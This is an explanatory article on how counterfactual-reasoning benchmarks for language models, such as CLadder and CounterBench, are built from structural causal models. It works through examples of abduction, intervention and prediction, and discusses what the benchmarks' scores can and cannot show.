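# Benchmarks for counterfactual reasoning in language models: how they are built from causal structures and what they measure

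## Causal models and the steps of a counterfactual inference

Counterfactual benchmarks are sets of questions that ask a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) what would have happened if some condition had been different. A question may concern a student's exam score if she had worked with a tutor, a computer program's output under a changed rule, or the number of objects in a photograph if one were missing. Researchers use these questions to test whether a model can adjust its answer when a premise changes. In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered eleven such datasets, covering ordinary text, arithmetic, code and images. The smallest has 274 questions and the largest 17,410.

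The computer scientist Judea Pearl and his collaborators developed the theory behind many of these tests. It defines "what would have happened" precisely and provides a way to compute the correct answer. It also shows when a question leaves out information needed for a single correct answer.

### Structural causal models and causal graphs

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that specify how each variable gets its value from its causes and from background factors. A background factor is an unobserved influence that the model builder chose not to explain. For an exam score, it might combine sleep, talent and luck. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the model as four things: a set U of background factors, a set V of variables that the model does explain, a set F of functions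 that assign values to the variables in V, and a probability distribution over U. All the randomness is in U. Once U has a value, the functions determine everything else. The textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) therefore treats one assignment of values to U as one individual, so two students with the same background factors are indistinguishable in the model.

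Yang and colleagues sort the variables of a counterfactual question into four roles, and illustrate them with a tutoring programme:

- The exposure X is the variable that the question changes. Here it is tutoring, with X = 1 for a student who has a tutor and X = 0 for one who does not.
- The covariate Z is a variable fixed before the exposure that may influence both exposure and outcome, such as parental income.
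- The mediator M is a variable through which the exposure affects the outcome, here weekly hours of study.
- The outcome Y is the variable whose changed value the question asks for, here the exam score.

A causal graph shows which variable appears in whose equation. It has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, and in the models that matter here it has no cycles, so nobody can follow the arrows from a variable back to itself. The general graph for the four roles has six arrows: Z→X, Z→M, Z→Y, X→M, M→Y and X→Y. In words, income influences whether a student gets a tutor, how long she studies and how well she does. Tutoring changes study time, study time changes the score, and tutoring also has some direct effect on the score that does not pass through study time. (When Yang and colleagues list the arrows for this example they leave out Z→M, although their function for study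 time takes Z as an input. Small discrepancies like this matter once somebody starts to grade graphs.)

The graph contains less information than the equations. The arrow X→Y shows that tutoring (X) affects scores (Y), but not whether it raises or lowers them, or by how much.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, divides questions about causes into three levels, association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). Association questions are about what one observation tells us about another, written P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where we find x. Intervention questions are about what happens if we set a variable ourselves, written P(y | do(x)). Counterfactual questions are about how a past case would have turned out under different conditions,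 such as "Would Kennedy be alive had Oswald not shot him?" They are written P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was x′ and the outcome was y′.

An invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how widely the three can differ. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves every resistant patient who takes it, but all other patients who take it die. High blood pressure occurs only in resistant patients, and physicians usually prescribe the drug to patients who have it. The question is how likely a patient is to survive with the drug.

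Among patients who took the drug, 74% survived. If a health official gave it to everybody, 25% would survive. Of the patients who did not take it and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it. Since a treated patient survives exactly when he is resistant, each figure is the share of resistant people in a different group. They are common among the treated because physicians gave the drug mostly to resistant patients. In the whole population they are a quarter. They are rare among the untreated dead, partly because most resistant patients got the drug and partly because many of those who didn't get it survived anyway. Withholding the drug from everyone would be better than giving it to everyone, since 40% would survive instead of 25%. Someone who looked only at the records would still recommend the drug, because just 32% of untreated patients survived, compared with 74% of treated patients.

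The 74% and the 25% differ because an intervention changes the graph. It replaces the equation for X with a constant, which deletes every arrow that points into X. In the general graph, the only such arrow is Z→X, so the other five remain. If a school assigns tutors by decree, parental income still influences study time and scores, but it no longer affects who has a tutor, so having a tutor is no longer a clue to income. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell call this surgery on the graph. They contrast it with conditioning, in which we look only at the cases where X has a given value and change nothing.

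The difference between intervention and counterfactual is harder to see, and even a perfect experiment can leave a counterfactual question unanswered. Suppose a fair coin decides who gets a pill, and half of each group recovers. In one model, the pill does nothing, and half the patients were going to recover anyway. In another, it cures those who would have stayed ill and harms those who would have recovered. Both models predict the same results for every possible trial. Now take a patient who recovered without the pill, and ask whether she would have recovered with it. The answer is yes under the first model and no under the second. No trial can determine which is right, because nobody can both take the pill and go without it on the same occasion. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level leave some questions at a higher level unanswered.

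A causal graph and a table of experimental results usually do not determine the answer to a counterfactual question. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, warns that the answer depends strongly on the details of the model, including exactly how the background factors enter. Test questions must therefore supply those details, or readers must be able to fill them in without much room for dispute.

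### Abduction, intervention, prediction

Computing a counterfactual from a full model takes three steps. Abduction infers the background factors of a case from what was observed. Intervention, which Pearl calls "action", sets the exposure to its new value and cuts its links to its causes. Prediction runs the altered equations with the background factors inferred by abduction. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, describes the steps in terms of time, as explaining the past from the evidence, changing history just enough to make the supposition true, and then working out what follows.

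The tutoring example, with equations added, shows each step. For students at one level of parental income, let

M = 3 + 4X + U_M

Y = 60 + 3M + 2X + U_Y

where U_M and U_Y are background factors that average zero. Because income is the same for all of these students, its contribution is already inside the constants 3 and 60. A particular student had no tutor (X = 0), studied 5 hours a week (M = 5) and scored 78 (Y = 78). What would she have scored with a tutor?

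In the *abduction* step, her study time gives 5 = 3 + 0 + U_M, so U_M = 2, which means she studies two hours more than her circumstances predict. Her score gives 78 = 60 + 15 + 0 + U_Y, so U_Y = 3.

*Intervention.* Set X = 1. Whatever equation decided who gets a tutor drops out, and Z→X goes with it.

*Prediction.* Study time becomes 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 hours. The score becomes 60 + 27 + 2 + 3 = 92.

If we know only a student's income level, give her a tutor, and assume average background factors, the model predicts that she studies 7 hours and scores 60 + 21 + 2 = 83. Both students have a tutor and the same equations apply to both, so the nine-point difference comes from what we learned from the first student's record: two extra hours of study at three points an hour, plus three further points. The 83 is the answer to an interventional question, "What does a student score if we give her a tutor?",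 while the 92 is the answer to a counterfactual question about a known person. According to *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023), the same procedure answers an interventional question if the abduction step is left empty, and a question about association if the intervention step is left empty. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that many benchmarks omit abduction and so pose interventional questions in counterfactual wording.

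Other slips lead to other numbers, which makes an item like this useful for diagnosis.

| Answer | Reasoning that leads to it |
|---|---|
| 92 | Keeps both background factors and lets study time rise to 9 hours |
| 86 | Keeps U_Y = 3 but forgets the student's extra study, so M = 7 |
| 83 | Ignores the student's record altogether |
| 80 | Changes X but leaves study time at 5 hours |

The last row shows a mistake about the mediator, study time (M), which must be recomputed because it is downstream of tutoring. Of the 14 points that tutoring adds, 12 come through study time and 2 come directly. If the question had changed study time instead ("what if she had studied 9 hours, still without a tutor?"), the intervention would delete the arrows into M, and the answer would be 60 + 27 + 0 + 3 = 90.

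The example is a weak test of counterfactual reasoning because tutoring adds 14 points for every student, so a language model can get the correct answer, 92, by adding 14 to 78 without inferring any background factor. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell note that all linear models share this property. If tutoring also doubles the effect of the background factor on the score, the equation becomes Y = 60 + 3M + 2X + (1 + X)U_Y. The average effect is still 14 points and the student's actual record still fits, but with a tutor she now scores 60 + 27 + 2 + 6 = 95, so adding 14 to 78 gives the wrong answer.

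Evidence can also be insufficient to determine the background factors. Suppose, in this altered model, that we know the student's score but not her study time. Many combinations of U_M and U_Y would produce a 78, and they lead to different scores with tutoring. Abduction then gives a probability for each combination, so the answer is a distribution of scores or their average. A question with a single numerical answer needs either enough observations to determine the factors or a stated distribution for them.

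The student who studied for 5 hours and scored 78 is an example from Yang and colleagues, who calculate that she would have scored 85 with a tutor. They do not write out their functions, so readers cannot recompute the figure. Their formula also has no background factors. It predicts study time from tutoring and income, and then the score from tutoring, income and the new study time, so it does not use the student's actual 5 hours or 78 points. It would therefore predict 85 for any untutored student with the same income, including one who had scored 90 without a tutor.

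"Abduction" has a wider meaning in language-model research, where it refers to finding a plausible explanation for incomplete observations. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) lists benchmarks of this kind, including tests of medical diagnosis and everyday explanation. In a structural causal model, abduction means only inferring background factors within known equations. Grammar also affects whether a question calls for an intervention. Pearl contrasts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", which most people accept, with "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", which few do. The first sentence supposes that Oswald is innocent in the actual world, where Kennedy is certainly dead. Only the second calls for an intervention, because it supposes that events went differently and leaves open whether Kennedy died.

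By convention, the three steps hold the background factors constant and break one causal law, the one that set X. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) develops the alternative, which keeps the laws and supposes a different past. On this reading, if she had had a tutor, her circumstances must already have been different. In this field, "counterfactual" means the version with an intervention unless a text says otherwise.

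### Items, reference answers and scores

A benchmark item is a question and everything the model gets to read with it. The reference answer is the answer the benchmark treats as correct. For the tutoring item, the model might read the two equations and the student's record, and the reference answer would be 92. Some benchmarks also store a reference graph, the causal graph they treat as correct for the item.

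The simplest score is the share of items answered correctly, but it means little without the chance score, which is the score expected from guessing. This is 25% with four equally likely options, 50% for yes-or-no questions, and close to zero for open numerical answers. When the reference answers are uneven, always giving the most common one scores higher than random guessing. If 70 of 100 reference answers are "yes", a program that always prints "yes" gets 70%, so a model's score of 72% shows very little.

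When the answer is a set of things, such as variables or arrows, all-or-nothing marking is harsh, and benchmarks often use F1 instead. Precision is the share of the model's entries that are correct, recall is the share of the correct entries that the model found, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model is asked to draw the six-arrow graph and returns five arrows: Z→X, Z→Y, M→Y, X→Y and M→X. The first four are correct. M→X is reversed, since tutoring influences study time in this example, and Z→M is missing. Precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6, and F1 is about 0.73.

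F1 gives every arrow the same weight, but some arrows affect the counterfactual answer more than others. If the model had only left out Z→M, its F1 would have been 0.91 and it could still have reached 92, because income stays the same in this question. The reversed arrow makes the answer wrong. In a graph where study time influences tutoring, giving the student a tutor leaves her study time at 5 hours, so her predicted score is 80.

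## Choosing which kind of counterfactual to test

Benchmark authors use the word "counterfactual" for very different tests. In the eleven datasets of Yang and colleagues, the counterfactual part of an item may be a "what if" about an everyday event, a new premise in an argument, an English sentence with its words reordered, or a made-up rule for writing code. Usage also differs between research fields. According to *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025), causal inference researchers usually mean an outcome that did not happen, while people who try to explain the decisions of AI systems mean a changed input. Suppose a bank's software refuses someone a loan. For a causal researcher, the counterfactual is the decision the applicant would have received with a higher income. For someone explaining the software, it is the higher income at which the software would have approved the loan.

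Researchers use "counterfactual" for at least five kinds of language model test: a structural counterfactual with hidden background factors, a "what if" question with all its causes stated, a familiar task under changed rules, a minimally edited pair of texts or images, and a premise that contradicts known facts. They disagree most about whether a counterfactual test must require the model to infer something about a past case.

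### A hidden number in a program

A structural counterfactual needs all three steps of abduction, intervention and prediction, because something that affects the outcome is missing from the question and the model has to work it out from what happened. A short program in *Executable Counterfactuals* is a clean example. It takes a number x and combines it with another number, r:

- If x is over 15 and r is under 5, the program returns x + r.
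- If x is over 15 and r is 5 or more, it returns r·x.
- If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

The computer draws r at random from the integers 2 to 8 and does not show it to the model. On one run, x was 10 and the program returned −6. What would that run have returned if x had been 20?

The abduction step finds r. Since 10 is not over 15, the program must have computed r − 10, and r − 10 = −6 gives r = 4. The counterfactual sets x to 20 and keeps r = 4. Because 20 is over 15 and 4 is under 5, the program returns 20 + 4 = 24.

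Without the −6, there is no way to choose among seven answers:

| Value of r | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 20 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |

The question "What does the program return for x = 20?" is then interventional. Its full answer is the bottom row, where each value has a probability of one in seven. The average is about 84, which the program can never return at x = 20.

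A question can also lose its abduction step if it includes the hidden value. Suppose the author leaves the observed run in the question but adds that r was 4. The wording is still counterfactual ("what would it have returned if ..."), but the model can ignore the run and evaluate the program at x = 20 and r = 4. *Executable Counterfactuals* creates an interventional version of each item this way, disclosing the hidden number and changing nothing else.

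Anyone can test a benchmark item by deleting the factual outcome and trying to answer the question again. If the remaining information still determines the answer, the item doesn't require abduction, even if it is worded as a counterfactual.

An item that passes the check may still be a poor test of abduction. If x goes from 10 to 12, both values fall under the rule r − x, and a model can subtract 2 from −6 without finding r, much as it could add 14 points in the tutoring example. Changing x from 10 to 20 makes a better question because a different rule then applies, under which the size of r decides which operation the program performs. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) generalize the shortcut in *Counterfactual reasoning*. For equations such as y = βx + u, where u is the background factor, they prove that a formula can give the answer directly from the observed values whenever x and y together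 determine u exactly. If u multiplies the outcome instead of adding to it, the formula rescales the observed y instead of shifting it.

Miller and colleagues also trained small networks of the kind behind language models only on sequences of such x–y pairs. Each sequence had its own β, which the network had to estimate from the examples. The examples were followed by a marker that picked out one observed pair and a new value of x. With enough examples, the networks came close to the lowest possible error. A version without attention, the mechanism that lets a network copy and compare earlier parts of its input, did not improve with more examples. Networks of this type can therefore learn to carry a background factor over from an observed case, at least when trained specifically to do so.

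### When the question states every cause

Most "what if" questions state everything that determines their answer. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) creates questions of this kind by changing the premise of plain factual ones, such as whether 6 is divisible by 2. It divides each question into T, which marks whether the premise is factual or altered, and Z, which is all the remaining content. The tutoring item would also be of this kind if its author listed the student's background factors (two extra hours and three extra points) next to the equations. The answer would still be 92, and a model could reach it by substitution.

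To answer correctly here, the model must put in the new value, recompute whatever depends on it and leave everything else unchanged. *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) isolates one of the several ways this can go wrong, using questions that contain no numbers. Suppose A causes B and B causes C, and the model is asked whether A still affects C after somebody sets B by hand. It does not, because the intervention cuts the arrow from A to B. If somebody sets A instead, both arrows remain and A still affects C.

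A model could be right about such a change by accident. Suppose A affects C, and still does after somebody sets A. A model that denies the effect both times would still be right that nothing changed. Kasetty and colleagues therefore give credit only when the model also gets the original relation right. With single letters as variable names, GPT-4-turbo scored at least 93% in every condition they tried in 2024, while LLaMA-2 scored between 16% and 69%.

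The formula that Yang and colleagues use for counterfactual outcomes belongs with these questions:

Y_x′ = f_Y(x′, f_M(x′, z), z)

Here x′ is the new value of the exposure, z is the covariate, f_M computes the mediator and f_Y computes the outcome. The right-hand side does not include the observed mediator m or outcome y, so the student's own record did not affect the predicted 85, which is an interventional prediction for students at her income level.

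The problem is easier to see when x′ is the value the exposure already had. Since nothing changes, the counterfactual should return what actually happened. The formula instead gives every untutored student at the same income level the same score, whatever she really got. It would be correct only if income and tutoring completely determined scores. The omission therefore matters for exam scores, but not for several of the eleven datasets, where the outcome comes from arithmetic or a program with no random input and so depends only on the given inputs.

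### Changed rules, edited pairs and false premises

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tests models on familiar tasks under unfamiliar conditions. It treats a task as a function from input to output within a "world", the set of conditions people normally take for granted. The counterfactual version keeps the task but changes the world. One of the paper's eleven tasks is arithmetic in an unusual number base. In another, the model judges whether four opening moves in chess are legal, first on a normal board and then on one where the knights and bishops have swapped places. Normally a knight on g1 can move to f3. After the swap, a bishop stands on g1 and neither white knight can reach f3, so an opening that begins with that move is illegal.

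To answer correctly, a model has to apply the procedure it already uses to the new starting position instead of reverting to the usual one. It doesn't have to infer anything from a past game. Its score on the altered board is meaningful only alongside two others. The first is its score on the normal board, since a model that can't judge legal moves there has no skill to transfer. The second is its score on what Wu and colleagues call a comprehension check, an easier question about the same altered world, such as where the knights and bishops start. A model that does well on both but misjudges legal moves on the altered board has probably learned something tied to the normal setup.

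The comparison also assumes that the altered task is no harder in itself, which is not always true. For example, one task is to name a given note of a well-known melody in a different key. Musicians often do this by recalling the note in the usual key and then shifting it, which takes one more step than the ordinary question.

Minimally edited pairs come from a different tradition, in which researchers change a text just enough to change its correct label. In a review, "The plot gripped me from the first scene" might become "The plot bored me from the first scene". *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) describes edits for many tasks, such as turning a positive review negative, changing a question so that it has a different answer, or altering the relation between two people in a sentence. According to *CREST* (2023), the new text should have a different label, stay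 close to the original and read fluently, and the edits should vary.

To pass a test built on such a pair, a model must label both sentences correctly. A classifier that relies on a cue the edit left unchanged, such as the word "plot", will give both sentences the same label and get one wrong, so the test usefully detects this reliance. But the label of the second sentence depends only on that sentence, and a reader who never saw the original could supply it. The same is true when the task is to match a picture and its edited copy with their captions. In both cases, the model can judge each item separately, without considering the counterfactual edit that a person made to create the pair.

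Story rewriting is more demanding because the model has to decide which parts of the original ending a change affects and keep the rest. In *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (2019), the researchers replace the second sentence of a five-sentence story with one that contradicts it, and the model must revise the last three so that the story makes sense again with as few changes as possible. Keeping the unaffected parts is fairly close to holding background factors constant, although there are no equations to determine which facts should stay the same.

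The last of the five kinds starts from a false premise. Wu and colleagues rewrote the premises of logic problems to contradict common sense, then asked whether a conclusion followed. For example, if all fish live in trees and salmon are fish, then salmon live in trees. To answer correctly, the model must reason from the premise and set aside what it has learned about salmon. These problems test whether stored knowledge interferes with deduction. They involve no hidden factor and often no causal relationship.

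### The dispute over abduction

*Executable Counterfactuals* (ICLR 2026) argues that many earlier studies leave the model nothing to infer, so a good score on them overstates the model's ability at counterfactual reasoning. It criticises the changed-rule tasks of Wu and colleagues, the formal yes-or-no questions of CounterBench, and several papers on edited text, among other works.

This criticism is correct as a point about definitions. A base-9 arithmetic question gives both the base and the digits, so there is no latent variable to infer. It is less clear that the earlier studies overstated anything. *Executable Counterfactuals* concedes in a footnote that many of them were about robustness or bias and never intended the causal sense. Wu and colleagues say that their counterfactuals are "simply defined as variations on the *default* conditions for a task". In a footnote, they informally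 compare the change of world to Pearl's do-operation, but even a strict reading of that comparison would place their tasks at the level of intervention. The criticism applies more strongly to Yang and colleagues, who adopt Pearl's three-step definition, including the inference of latent variables, but do not test that inference in any of their four evaluation tasks (finding the variables, drawing the graph, spotting the intervention, and predicting the outcome).

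The other reply is that following a changed premise is worth testing for its own sake. Kasetty and colleagues give the example of a language model that helps plan experiments. The model is told that A causes both B and C, and has to determine whether B affects C. A correlation between B and C in observational data doesn't show that it does, because A could produce the correlation. If the model is then told that somebody set B directly and the correlation persisted, it should conclude that B does affect C. This inference requires no abduction about an individual case, but a model that gets it wrong will give bad advice. Wu and colleagues test addition in base 9 for a different reason. Few people need it, but success suggests that a model has learned addition in general and not only in base 10.

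The six strong models that *Executable Counterfactuals* compared in 2025 all did worse when r was hidden than when it was disclosed. This is good evidence that a score on the disclosed version can't replace a score on the hidden one. It is weaker evidence that models have trouble with counterfactuals specifically, because the hidden version also takes more steps. The model has to run the program backwards to find r before it can run it forwards. A benchmark author could help separate trouble with counterfactuals from trouble with the extra steps by adding a third question to each pair: if the program returned −6 at x = 10, what was r? A model that gets this wrong has trouble with the algebra. A model that finds r = 4 but doesn't answer 24 on the hidden version has either failed to use that value in the new run or made a mistake in the final calculation.

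### Questions without equations

Nobody has the equations for most of the "what if" questions people ask. An older philosophical account, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970, does not need them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) calls it arguably the most popular in the field. It orders all the ways the world could have been by how much they resemble the actual world. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C holds in all of the nearest worlds in which A happens. For example, "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true because the nearest worlds where I strike it still have oxygen and a dry match.

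The answer then depends on which worlds count as near. Lewis at first relied on ordinary overall resemblance, and the philosopher Kit Fine gave a counterexample. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles, and never pressed it. Most people accept that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch resembles ours far more than a world with a nuclear war does. Lewis replied that avoiding large violations of the laws of nature matters most, then keeping as much of history as possible exactly the same, then avoiding small violations. Rough similarity in what follows counts for little or nothing. The short circuit requires an extra small violation and gains only rough similarity, so the world with the war is nearer. An intervention in a structural causal model gives much the same result,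 since it too breaks only a single law.

The two approaches can still differ. Someone invites you to bet on heads, you decline, and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet heads, you would have won" sounds true, but it is true only if the coin would still have landed heads, and Lewis admitted that he didn't know what to make of such examples. A structural causal model gives a clear answer if the modeller treats the toss as a background factor that betting does not influence. Abduction fixes the toss as heads, the intervention changes your choice to betting, and the resulting outcome is that you win.

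A counterfactual question can have more than one defensible answer until the benchmark author specifies what stays the same. The encyclopedia includes W. V. Quine's example of whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults if he had been in charge during the Korean War. Someone discussing Caesar's ruthlessness will say the bomb, and someone discussing his choice of weapons may say catapults, because they hold different things fixed. The benchmark author could fix the weapons by adding "with the weapons of 1950 at his disposal." The size of a wording change is also no guide to how much the situation changes. "The dam held" and "the dam burst" differ by one word, but the valley below would look very different.

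Impossible premises are a harder case. If no possible world makes the premise true, the standard theories count every conclusion as true because there is no counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is mathematically impossible. On these theories, "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger" is true. Few people would accept that, and philosophers disagree about how to fix the theories. Benchmark authors who alter mathematical facts soon run into this problem. For example, an item might ask whether 12 would still be even if 6 were odd. Unless they specify in the item which other facts of arithmetic still hold, they have no basis for marking either answer wrong.

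One option is to score a model's explanation instead of its conclusion, as Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) do in *The Illusion of What If*, citing Lewis among their reasons. Their 220 questions are of the type "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?", where one good answer might describe slower growth of the mobile internet and another the use of other portable devices. They collected 611 candidates from web forums and similar sources and rejected 64%, keeping those with a clear premise, enough context and consequences that take several steps to trace. A high score means that the model was judged to argue well, but nobody can check whether the world would really have gone that way.

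The table adds these open questions to the five kinds of test.

| Kind of test | What a correct answer requires | Claim that a high score can support |
|---|---|---|
| Structural counterfactual with hidden background factors | Inferring the factors from the observed case, changing the exposure and recomputing the outcome | The model can work out what would have happened in a particular case, for equations of the type tested |
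| "What if" question with all causes stated | Putting in the new value and recomputing whatever depends on it | The model can follow the effects of an intervention |
| Familiar task under changed rules | Applying the usual procedure under the new condition | The skill does not depend on the usual condition, provided that both versions are about equally hard |
| Minimally edited pair | The right answer for both members | The model responds to the feature that the edit changed |
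| Premise that contradicts known facts | Reasoning from the premise and setting aside knowledge that conflicts with it | The model can keep a supposition separate from stored facts |
| Open "what if" question without equations | An explanation that keeps to the premise and connects each step to the next | The model can give a coherent causal account, whether or not its predicted outcome is right |

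## Generating questions from a known causal model

If an author writes the causal model before the questions, a computer can calculate every reference answer. The best-known benchmark of this kind is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023 along with the program that generates its questions. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) count over 380 citations of CLadder and more than 20 other evaluations that use its data.

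### From a graph to a yes-or-no question

CLadder's generator starts from a small causal graph in which every variable is an event that either happens or doesn't. *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) includes an example about a husband and wife who share an alarm clock. Whether the husband sets the alarm influences whether the wife does, and both influence whether it rings. His action is the exposure, hers is the mediator, and the ringing is the outcome.

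The generator then assigns probabilities. The wife sets the alarm 74% of the time when her husband doesn't, and 24% of the time when he does. The chance that it rings depends on both of them:

| | Wife doesn't set it | Wife sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Husband doesn't set it | 8% | 54% |
| Husband sets it | 41% | 86% |

Next comes the query type. CLadder has ten, including the correlation between two events, the average effect of an intervention, and several effects that are defined through counterfactuals. This item is about the natural direct effect, which is how much more often the alarm would ring if the husband set it while his wife did whatever she would have done had he not. To compute it, the program takes the husband's effect in each column and weights it by how often the wife would be in that column if he did nothing:

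0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) = 0.086 + 0.237 ≈ 0.32

The effect is positive, so the reference answer is "yes".

The same numbers can be used to generate other questions. The natural indirect effect is the change in the chance of ringing if the husband doesn't set the alarm but his wife behaves as she would if he had. The probability that she sets it drops from 74% to 24%, so the chance of ringing changes by (0.24 − 0.74) × (0.54 − 0.08) = −0.23. The answer to whether he makes the alarm more likely to ring *through her* is therefore "no". His total effect is about +0.10, so the answer to a question about that is "yes" again.

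These effects count as counterfactual because they combine two incompatible assumptions, that the husband sets the alarm and that his wife acts as if he hadn't. But they are averages over all couples. The question doesn't give an observed case like the student who studied 5 hours and scored 78, so a model has no background factors to infer.

Templates then turn the graph and the numbers into English. The wording is stiff ("the probability of ringing alarm is 8%"), but the opening sentence usefully describes a hypothetical world "without any unmentioned factors or causal relationships".

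A benchmark's author can also rename the variables to keep a language model from relying on what it knows about the world. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025) describes three versions of CLadder. The commonsense version uses ordinary stories. The anti-commonsense version replaces one variable with an unrelated concept, so that ear shape might affect tar in the lungs. The nonsense version uses invented words for all the variables, as in "zory affects gwet". The main release contains 10,112 questions across the versions, 3,792 of them at the counterfactual level.

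The last step is to balance the answers. A generator can turn a "yes" into a "no" by asking whether something decreases instead of increases, but evenly split answers can still be completely predictable from the wording. CLadder's questions about collider bias have this predictability. For example, if talent and effort both help students get into an elite institution, the two are negatively correlated among those admitted, because a student with less talent usually needed more effort to get in. The question gives the correlation, for instance −0.66, and asks whether talent affects effort. Clarke and colleagues found in the code that the answer depends only on the wording, with "does X affect Y" always answered "no" and "does X not affect Y" always answered "yes". To fix this, the author would have to balance the answers within each wording by adding graphs in which talent does affect effort.

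### Scores on CLadder

In 2023, GPT-4 answered 62.0% of CLadder's questions correctly. Jin and colleagues raised this to 70.4% with CausalCoT, a prompt that tells the model to write down the graph, identify the query type and apply the matching formula. On counterfactual questions, the score rose only from 60.6% to 62.1%. Variable names made little difference on average. With CausalCoT, GPT-4 scored 69.3% on the commonsense version, 70.1% on the anti-commonsense version and 71.6% on the nonsense version. But a single word can matter a lot in a particular question. Clarke and colleagues found one that GPT-5.2 got right in all 100 runs, but almost always got wrong after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

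Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have since done much better. In 2025, Vamosi measured overall scores of 84.2% for Qwen3-32B and 78.0% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. At the counterfactual level, they scored 71.5% and 67.9%. When the two models debated the questions they disagreed on, their overall scores rose to 89.4% and 87.5%.

Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new CLadder questions in 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on them with reasoning and 81.4% without, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5% and 84.4%. Three graduate students had averaged 94.8% on a sample of 100 of the original questions, so CLadder can now do little to distinguish strong reasoning models from one another, though it still distinguishes models that answer immediately.

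The meaning of the high scores is less clear. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many simple decision trees, on surface features such as the first two probabilities in a question, its length, and whether it contains the word "not". The forest has no representation of a causal graph, yet it scored 87%. For many questions about average effects, it only has to compare the first two probabilities and check whether the question says "increase" or "decrease".

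| Query type | Random forest | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 94.5% |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Natural indirect effect | 81.5% | 93.3% |
| Natural direct effect | 81.2% | 89.6% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 94.0% |

Clarke and colleagues conclude that language models most likely score well because they picked up such patterns from published CLadder data. The first two rows don't rule this out, but the last row fits much less well. It covers deterministic counterfactuals, in which events follow with certainty from their causes. The forest does no better than chance on these questions, while GPT-5.5 is nearly always right. These surface features therefore don't explain GPT-5.5's score, though a subtler pattern could.

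### CounterBench

Chen, Singh and colleagues, in *CounterBench*, build a whole benchmark from deterministic questions. It has 1,200 of them, all yes-or-no, in five types:

| Type | What the question supposes |
|---|---|
| Basic | One event is different |
| Joint | Two events are different at once |
| Nested | One event is different, and under that supposition a second one is too |
| Conditional | One event is different, and the question reports that another was observed |
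| Backdoor | One event is different, and it shares a cause with the outcome |

Four question types have 250 questions each, and one has 200. Each question involves 5 to 9 events, with 240 questions at each size. Half the answers are "yes" and half are "no" within each type and each size. The events have invented names such as "Ziklo" and "Kelp", and the ordinary meaning of "kelp" doesn't help answer the questions.

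A basic question with five events might read: "Ziklo causes Prand, Prand causes Morv, Morv causes Teglo, and Teglo causes Wusk. Would Wusk occur if not Ziklo instead of Ziklo?" In the underlying model, each event takes the value of the one before it. Setting Ziklo to 0 sets Prand, Morv, Teglo and Wusk to 0 in turn, so the answer is "no".

In another example, Ziklo and Prand *together* cause Morv, Morv causes Teglo, and Teglo causes Wusk. We observed Prand. The question is "Would Wusk occur if not Ziklo instead of Ziklo?" "Together" means that Morv needs both causes, so Morv = Ziklo AND Prand = 0 AND 1 = 0. Teglo and Wusk are then also 0, and the answer is again "no". If Ziklo had been absent and the question were whether Wusk would occur with Ziklo present, Morv would be 1 AND 1 = 1 and the answer would be "yes".

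Longer questions of this kind are not much harder. If every event either copies its one cause or needs all of its causes, the outcome occurs exactly when all the starting events that lead to it occur, so a solver can ignore the events in between. If Ziklo is removed and a path of arrows leads from it to Wusk, the answer is "no", whether the path has three steps or eight. This shortcut needs a small adjustment when the question also sets an event in the middle of the path. To make longer questions harder, an author could include events that need only one of several causes, or events that a cause prevents.

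### Causes that the question does not list

Both answers above assume that Prand happens only if Ziklo does. "Ziklo causes Prand" means that Prand happens if Ziklo does, but it leaves open whether Prand can have other causes. Rain makes a pavement wet, for example, but a burst pipe can also make it wet on a dry day. Inferring "no wet pavement" from "no rain" is a fallacy that logicians call denying the antecedent.

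In a structural causal model, the reference answer requires the equation Prand = Ziklo. A reader who allows for other causes would write Prand = Ziklo OR U, where U represents all other possible causes of Prand. Abduction can't determine U, because Ziklo actually happened and Prand would have followed whatever U was. Without Ziklo, Prand occurs only if U is 1, and nothing in the question indicates whether it is.

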